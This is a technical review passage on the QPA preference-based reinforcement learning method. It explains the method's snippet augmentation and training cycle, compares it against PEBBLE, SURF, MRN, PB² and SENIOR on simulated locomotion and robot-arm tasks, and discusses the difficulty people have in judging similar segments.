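QPA's data augmentation extends SURF's temporal cropping. Each time an answered query enters a training batch, QPA cuts 20 pairs of shorter snippets from the query's two 50-step segments and gives every pair the overseer's original answer. SURF cuts only one new pair per answered query at each update. In both methods, the two snippets in a pair share a random length, which in QPA is between 35 and 45 steps.

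In QPA, a 35-step snippet can start at 16 places in a 50-step segment, which allows 256 pairs, and a 45-step snippet can start at 6, which allows 36. Over all the lengths, one answer yields 1,441 pairs, and SURF's longer crops from longer segments give the same total. QPA goes through these pairs faster and removes a slightly larger part of each segment.

The extra examples contain no new judgements, and some of their labels may be wrong. Suppose the overseer rejects a segment only because the walker stumbles in the last five steps. About half of QPA's random crops would leave out the stumble entirely, and the reward model would learn to prefer the other segment with nothing in the crops to justify it. Such errors are more likely when the two segments are close in quality, as they often are when both come from the same recent policy.

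Augmentation also adds computation. For each answered query in a batch, QPA's single reward model processes about 800 steps per side (20 snippets averaging 40 steps each), compared with 150 for PEBBLE's three reward models combined. With batches of equal size, the added computation exceeds what QPA saves in reward training by not using an ensemble.

QPA worked well with 0, 10, 20 and 100 snippet pairs per query. Using more pairs did not always improve performance, and Hu and colleagues chose 20 for every task.

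### One cycle of the algorithm

QPA changes about 20 lines of the B-Pref code. Training can begin with PEBBLE's unsupervised exploration, which lasts 9,000 steps in these experiments. After that the same cycle repeats. On Walker-walk, the cycle around the fifth feedback session goes like this:

1. The agent takes 20,000 steps. The system stores each one in both the replay buffer and the policy-aligned buffer.
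2. The system draws ten pairs of segments at random from the policy-aligned buffer, and the overseer picks the better segment in each. There are now 50 answers.
3. To update the reward model, the system samples a batch from all 50 answers, cuts 20 snippet pairs from each query in it and minimises the cross-entropy loss on the snippets. It repeats this for many updates.
4. The system relabels the stored experience with the new rewards. The published pseudocode mentions only the replay buffer here, but the recent half of each batch needs the new rewards as well.
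5. The agent updates its critic and policy on hybrid batches and goes on acting until the next session.

Half of each batch used to train the critic comes from recent behaviour, but the reward model trains on all the preference labels collected so far. New labels make up only 20% of these in the fifth session and 10% in the tenth.

QPA's optional exploration phase inherits a weakness from PEBBLE. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out that PEBBLE keeps the policy from this phase but resets the critic. The new critic learns from a reward model trained on very few answers, and its poor guidance can erase what the policy had learned. They found that performance dropped sharply at this point on Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk when 30% of the answers were wrong. To prevent this, they train the reward model on the exploration reward beforehand, so that the agent can keep both its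 critic and its policy. Hybrid replay does not address this problem, because fresh transitions help the critic little while their rewards are still unreliable.

### What each part contributes

Hu and colleagues added the three parts to PEBBLE one at a time. Policy-aligned query selection improved the results by itself, and adding hybrid replay improved them further. They call this combination indispensable. Without policy-aligned queries, hybrid replay improved the results only slightly, and only on certain tasks.

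This pattern suggests that the choice of queries accounts for most of the gain and that hybrid replay mainly helps the agent exploit it. It also fits Korniak and colleagues' finding that recency alone helps little at high replay volumes. The evidence is rough, though, because Hu and colleagues published this comparison only as learning curves, without scores for each variant.

Data augmentation is the least dependable of the three. It improved performance in most cases but not all, and QPA also performed well without it. Hu and colleagues don't explain why it sometimes didn't help. Cropping may have removed the moment on which the overseer's choice depended.

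## Results against PEBBLE and SURF, and in later tests

Hu and colleagues compared the complete method with PEBBLE and SURF on nine simulated tasks. Six are locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), in which a jointed body has to walk, run or stand. They are scored by return, the total true reward over a 1,000-step episode, which can be at most 1,000. The other three are robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, scored by the percentage of attempts that succeed.

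Hu and colleagues ran each method five times with different random seeds. The error-free scripted overseer answered the same number of queries for every method, on the same schedule, and stopped at the same point as in the SURF experiments. As a reference, they also trained SAC on the true reward, which shows roughly how well the shared learning algorithm does when it doesn't have to infer the reward. The table gives final averages and standard deviations.

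| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 60 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 | 672 ± 129 | 949 ± 22 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Walker-walk | 150 | 571 ± 168 | 830 ± 38 | 862 ± 128 | 949 ± 22 |
| Walker-run | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 400 ± 144 | 468 ± 153 | 832 ± 22 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
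| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 ± 20 |
| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | 660 ± 129 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 ± 86 |
| Door-unlock | 2,000 | 74% ± 38 | 51% ± 38 | 80% ± 38 | 100% ± 0 |
| Drawer-open | 3,000 | 58% ± 41 | 47% ± 43 | 65% ± 43 | 92% ± 17 |
| Door-open | 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 50% ± 42 | 84% ± 15 | 100% ± 0 |

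QPA had a higher average than SURF and PEBBLE on every task. Its mean return over the six locomotion tasks was 593, compared with 449 for SURF, 405 for PEBBLE and 780 for SAC with the true reward. These means use the 100-query runs for Walker-walk.

Scores vary widely across the five runs. On Walker-walk with 100 queries, QPA's lead over PEBBLE is about four standard errors (one standard error is the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce). The lead is a little over two on Walker-run and about one to one and a half on the other four locomotion tasks, which is too small to show that QPA is better on any one of those four. QPA's lead on all nine tasks is better evidence, because it would happen only about once in 500 tries if the two methods were equally good.

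### How many queries QPA saves

On Walker-walk, QPA with 60 queries beat PEBBLE with 150, so it needed at least 60% fewer queries to match PEBBLE's score. The reduction relative to SURF depends on the target score. QPA with 60 queries also beat SURF with 100, but SURF with 150 queries scored 830, slightly higher than QPA with 100. By linear interpolation, QPA would need a little over 120 queries to reach 830.

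The savings on other tasks vary. On Cheetah-run, QPA scored 529 with 60 queries, slightly more than PEBBLE, which averaged 521 with 100 queries and 499 with 140. PEBBLE's lower score with more queries shows how noisy the figures are. On Quadruped-run, QPA with 600 queries (404) roughly equalled PEBBLE with 1,000. On Humanoid-stand, 5,000 queries were too few for any method to do well. QPA scored 79, SURF 45 and PEBBLE 28.

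The savings in human time are modest. At three to five seconds per answer, 90 fewer answers on Walker-walk would save a person less than eight minutes, and 400 fewer on Quadruped-run would save 20 to 33 minutes.

### The manipulation tasks

On the three Meta-World tasks, QPA led PEBBLE by 5 to 7 percentage points, with standard deviations mostly near 40. Five seeds are too few to distinguish a lead this small from chance. Large spreads are typical on these tasks because a run tends to either master the task or fail at it. For example, PEBBLE's figures on Door-open are exactly what four runs with 99.5% success and one with 0% would give. If that is what happened, success in the failed run would have raised PEBBLE's average by about 20 points and put it ahead of QPA.

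QPA's lead over SURF was much larger, at 18 to 34 points, because SURF did worse than PEBBLE on all three tasks. This is surprising given SURF's strong result on Window Open in its own paper. Hu and colleagues ran SURF's released code with the settings from that paper.

Others have also gotten weak results from SURF. In *STAR* (NeurIPS 2025), Bai, Zhao and colleagues ran both methods on three other Meta-World tasks and divided each score by SAC's. SURF averaged 0.31 and PEBBLE 0.36. On three DMControl tasks, SURF averaged 0.55 and PEBBLE 0.70. They also found that SURF's critic overestimated the value of its policy by 32% on Cheetah-run. Pseudo-labels that make the reward model overconfident could contribute to this, though the experiment doesn't test that. SURF's advantage over PEBBLE may therefore be hard to reproduce, and PEBBLE is the harder baseline to beat for manipulation.

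The benchmark compares methods that differ in more than their choice of queries, so you can't tell from the scores in the table how much of a lead comes from the age of the queries. QPA also trains a single reward model and uses more data augmentation. On manipulation tasks, its policy-aligned buffers are larger, which brings its queries closer in age to those of PEBBLE and SURF. The component tests give some indication of the effect of query age, but only for locomotion.

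### Comparison with MRN

Hu and colleagues also compared QPA with another strong baseline, Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), which Runze Liu and three co-authors introduced in 2022. MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the Q-function trained on it agrees with the overseer's answers. Hu and colleagues ran MRN on the locomotion tasks with the settings from its paper, and QPA did better on most of them. They also combined the two methods by restricting MRN's queries to recent behaviour, which they say can further improve MRN. The methods are compatible because MRN changes how the reward model learns from answers, while policy-aligned selection changes which answers it gets.

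Hu and colleagues did not compare QPA with MRN on manipulation tasks, where MRN seems to be strongest. In the runs by Bai and colleagues, MRN reached 0.61 of SAC's score on Meta-World, compared with 0.36 for PEBBLE. The difference was much smaller on DMControl, at 0.78 against 0.70. Bai is also a co-author of the MRN paper.

### Learning faster than with the true reward

On Quadruped-walk and Quadruped-run, QPA was ahead of SAC trained on the true reward early in training, but it stalled once the feedback stopped. Hu and colleagues therefore ran QPA with a larger feedback budget and let the overseer answer queries throughout training. In these runs, QPA often learned faster than SAC, and it reached higher scores on Quadruped-run.

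They attribute this to the learned reward containing information about the longer term. The true reward in these tasks scores each step on qualities such as current speed and posture. The reward model learns from the totals of whole segments, so it can credit a step for what usually follows it. For example, a robot may have to crouch before a powerful stride. The crouch itself earns little true reward, but if the overseer keeps preferring segments that contain crouches, the reward model may score it highly. The agent then receives reward for the crouch immediately, without waiting for its critic to propagate value back from the stride.

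This is plausible, but hybrid replay may also speed up learning, since Sinha and colleagues found that favouring recent transitions can help an agent even with a fixed reward. Running SAC on the true reward with hybrid replay would separate the two explanations.

### A test with human answers

Hu and colleagues also tested QPA on Cheetah-run with 100 human preferences, given by two of them, and it again learned clearly faster than PEBBLE. An agent trained with the scripted overseer often behaved aggressively and sometimes rolled over, while the one trained on human preferences moved more naturally. The scripted overseer judges by the true reward, which on this task depends only on forward speed. In one pair, it preferred a cheetah sliding forward on its back to one standing still. A person would be unlikely to make that choice.

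This is a small test on one task, and the labellers had a stake in the result. They could also skip pairs they found hard to judge, and skipped pairs didn't count towards the 100. Someone who skips one pair in three has to watch 150 pairs to give 100 answers. Hu and colleagues don't report how many pairs the labellers skipped for each method, so the test can't show how much human effort QPA saved. Labellers may have skipped more pairs with QPA, because two clips of recent behaviour tend to look alike.

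### Why similar segments are hard to compare

Several experiments have measured how well people compare segments with similar true returns. For *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare pairs of segments with different gaps in true return. People's answers disagreed with the true reward more often when the gap was smaller.

They also argue that choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement, as PEBBLE and SURF do, makes the problem worse. Suppose each reward model's estimate of the gap between two segments is off by up to 1. If the true gap is 5, the predicted probabilities range only from 0.98 to 0.998. If the true gap is 0, they range from 0.27 to 0.73. The reward models therefore disagree most about segments of equal value, and the system picks those pairs. The argument assumes that the reward models make errors of the same size on every segment. In practice they will make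 larger errors on unfamiliar behaviour, so disagreement can also select pairs that are easy to tell apart.

Xiao Hu and Qing-Shan Jia, who both worked on QPA, also took up the problem in offline learning, where the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded behaviour. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to place segments far from each other when people can easily tell them apart, and used the distances to choose clearer queries. They compared it with OPRL, an offline method that selects queries by ensemble disagreement, in a test with human labellers on Walker-walk.

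| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the labellers could judge | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that agreed with the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Final return | 421 | 266 |

Each method had three runs of 100 answers. With OPRL, the labellers skipped nearly half of the pairs, and a third of their answers disagreed with the true reward. Mu and colleagues did not test QPA, and offline learning has no current behaviour to draw queries from. But the results show that PEBBLE's way of choosing queries can also produce pairs that people find hard to judge.

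Pairs from a single policy have a further problem, which Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) call policy bias in *DAPPER*. Each version of a policy is a small update of the last, so its trajectories tend to resemble earlier ones. To see how well people judge close comparisons, they showed five participants videos of a four-legged robot and asked which of two gaits was closer to a reference video in body height and tilt. Everyone judged the same 105 pairs and could answer "Can't decide". Participants chose that option about 60% of the time for the closest pairs and never for the most clearly different ones. An answer took about seven seconds, longer than in Christiano and colleagues' experiments.

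To fix this, DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch after every update of the reward model and has the overseer compare it with earlier policies. A second network learns from the "Can't decide" answers which comparisons people can judge, and the agent receives extra reward for behavior that is easy to tell apart from that of earlier policies. In simulation, with a scripted overseer that could judge only clearly different pairs, DAPPER learned the target posture, while the methods that took both clips from one policy, including PEBBLE and SURF, ran short of pairs the overseer could judge. Kadokawa and colleagues did not test QPA. Its queries come from a narrower stretch of training than PEBBLE's, so it would probably face the same shortage. However, DAPPER needs a lot of computation because it discards the trained policy each time.

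### QPA with an overseer who guesses

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, tested QPA with a scripted overseer that cannot judge close pairs. It answers at random if the returns of the two segments differ by less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the larger return. For returns of 40 and 37, it guesses when $\epsilon = 0.1$ but picks the 40 when $\epsilon = 0.05$. They ran four of the DMControl tasks with ten seeds each, twice as many as Hu and colleagues used.

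In Driss and colleagues' tests on Walker-walk, with 100 queries and $\epsilon = 0.1$, QPA reached a return of around 400 and PEBBLE about 350. QPA led by more than 400 points in the QPA paper's error-free runs with the same number of queries. The runs are not exactly comparable, but Driss and colleagues built on the QPA code and used the official versions of the other methods. Most of QPA's lead on this task seems to depend on the overseer labelling close pairs correctly.

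Their own method, PB², reached about 750 under the same conditions. With an error-free overseer, it did about as well as QPA. PB² trains three agents on a shared reward model. One simply maximises the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus for visiting states that a classifier can recognise as theirs, as long as their return stays within 10% of the first agent's. The overseer then compares segments from different agents. Like QPA, PB² asks about recent behaviour, so the two methods differ mainly in where the variety comes from. But in some environments, PB² remained competitive when Driss and colleagues removed its focus on recent behaviour.

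They also ran two navigation tasks with very small budgets and five seeds. A return closer to zero is better in 2D Navigation, and a higher return is better in PointMaze.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Navigation | 4 | −324 ± 66 | −406 ± 165 |
| 2D Navigation | 6 | −156 ± 41 | −285 ± 160 |
| 2D Navigation | 8 | −196 ± 96 | −235 ± 155 |
| 2D Navigation | 10 | −165 ± 71 | −112 ± 24 |
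| PointMaze | 8 | 33 ± 31 | 31 ± 37 |
| PointMaze | 12 | 81 ± 63 | 64 ± 55 |
| PointMaze | 16 | 91 ± 60 | 116 ± 19 |
| PointMaze | 20 | 98 ± 53 | 111 ± 14 |

QPA trailed PEBBLE at the smaller budgets and overtook it at the larger ones. The spreads are too wide to be sure of any single row, but the same pattern appears in both tasks. QPA is meant to save feedback, so one would hope for the opposite pattern. The first task closely resembles the navigation example in the QPA paper, where policy-aligned selection did better with eight queries, although that example used segments of only five steps.

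One PointMaze run shows how QPA can get stuck. After the same four queries, QPA and PB² had learned similar reward models that favoured the upper left of the maze. By 20 queries, one of PB²'s agents had found the way to the goal, and comparing its behaviour with that of the other agents had corrected their shared reward model. QPA's single agent was still in the upper left, and because its queries came from its own recent behaviour, the overseer never saw anything better. Hu and colleagues' locomotion tests, in which queries about old behaviour were only harmful, had no dead ends of this kind.

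### SENIOR and the Meta-World tasks

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive outside test of QPA on manipulation in *SENIOR*. They compared QPA and four other existing methods on six Meta-World tasks, with five runs per task and an error-free scripted overseer. Their own method, SENIOR, picks pairs of segments in which the arm moves visibly and in different directions. It also rewards the agent for visiting states that are common in the answered queries but that the agent has seldom reached. The table shows success rates after one million steps, using the stronger version of SENIOR, which is built on MRN.

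| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | QPA | MRN | SENIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 250 | 82% | 90% | 60% | 98% |
| Handle Press | 250 | 42% | 80% | 62% | 100% |
| Window Open | 250 | 20% | 36% | 44% | 90% |
| Window Close | 250 | 60% | 26% | 66% | 100% |
| Door Open | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 38% | 100% |
| Door Unlock | 1,000 | 52% | 28% | 52% | 96% |
| Average | | 53% | 53% | 54% | 97% |

QPA and PEBBLE tied on average, but their results differed widely on individual tasks. QPA was 38 points ahead on Handle Press and 34 behind on Window Close. Each average covers five runs, so one run can move it by 20 points, and two runs could account for either gap.

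Two of the tasks also appear in the QPA paper, with more queries. On Door Unlock, QPA led PEBBLE by 6 points with 2,000 queries in that paper but trailed it by 24 with 1,000 in this test. On Door Open, QPA led by 5 points with 3,000 queries in the paper and tied with PEBBLE with 1,000 in this test. If aligned queries were especially valuable when feedback is scarce, QPA's lead should have grown with fewer queries.

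Ni and colleagues were promoting SENIOR, a rival to QPA, and tuned its exploration settings for the best results, which is a reason for caution about its margin. This matters less for the tie between QPA and PEBBLE, since they had no obvious reason to favour either. Their setup also differs from Hu and colleagues' in ways that could affect the tie. They had PEBBLE select queries by entropy, and they used narrower networks and training batches half the size. They kept QPA's large buffers of 30 or 60 trajectories for manipulation tasks.

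They then moved policies for four tasks from simulation to a real robot arm, choosing the best run of each method and giving it 20 attempts per task. On average, QPA succeeded in 49% of attempts, PEBBLE in 34% and SENIOR in 84%. QPA was far better than PEBBLE at closing a door (95% against 45%) but worse at opening one (30% against 50%), although its door-opening policy had succeeded every time in simulation.
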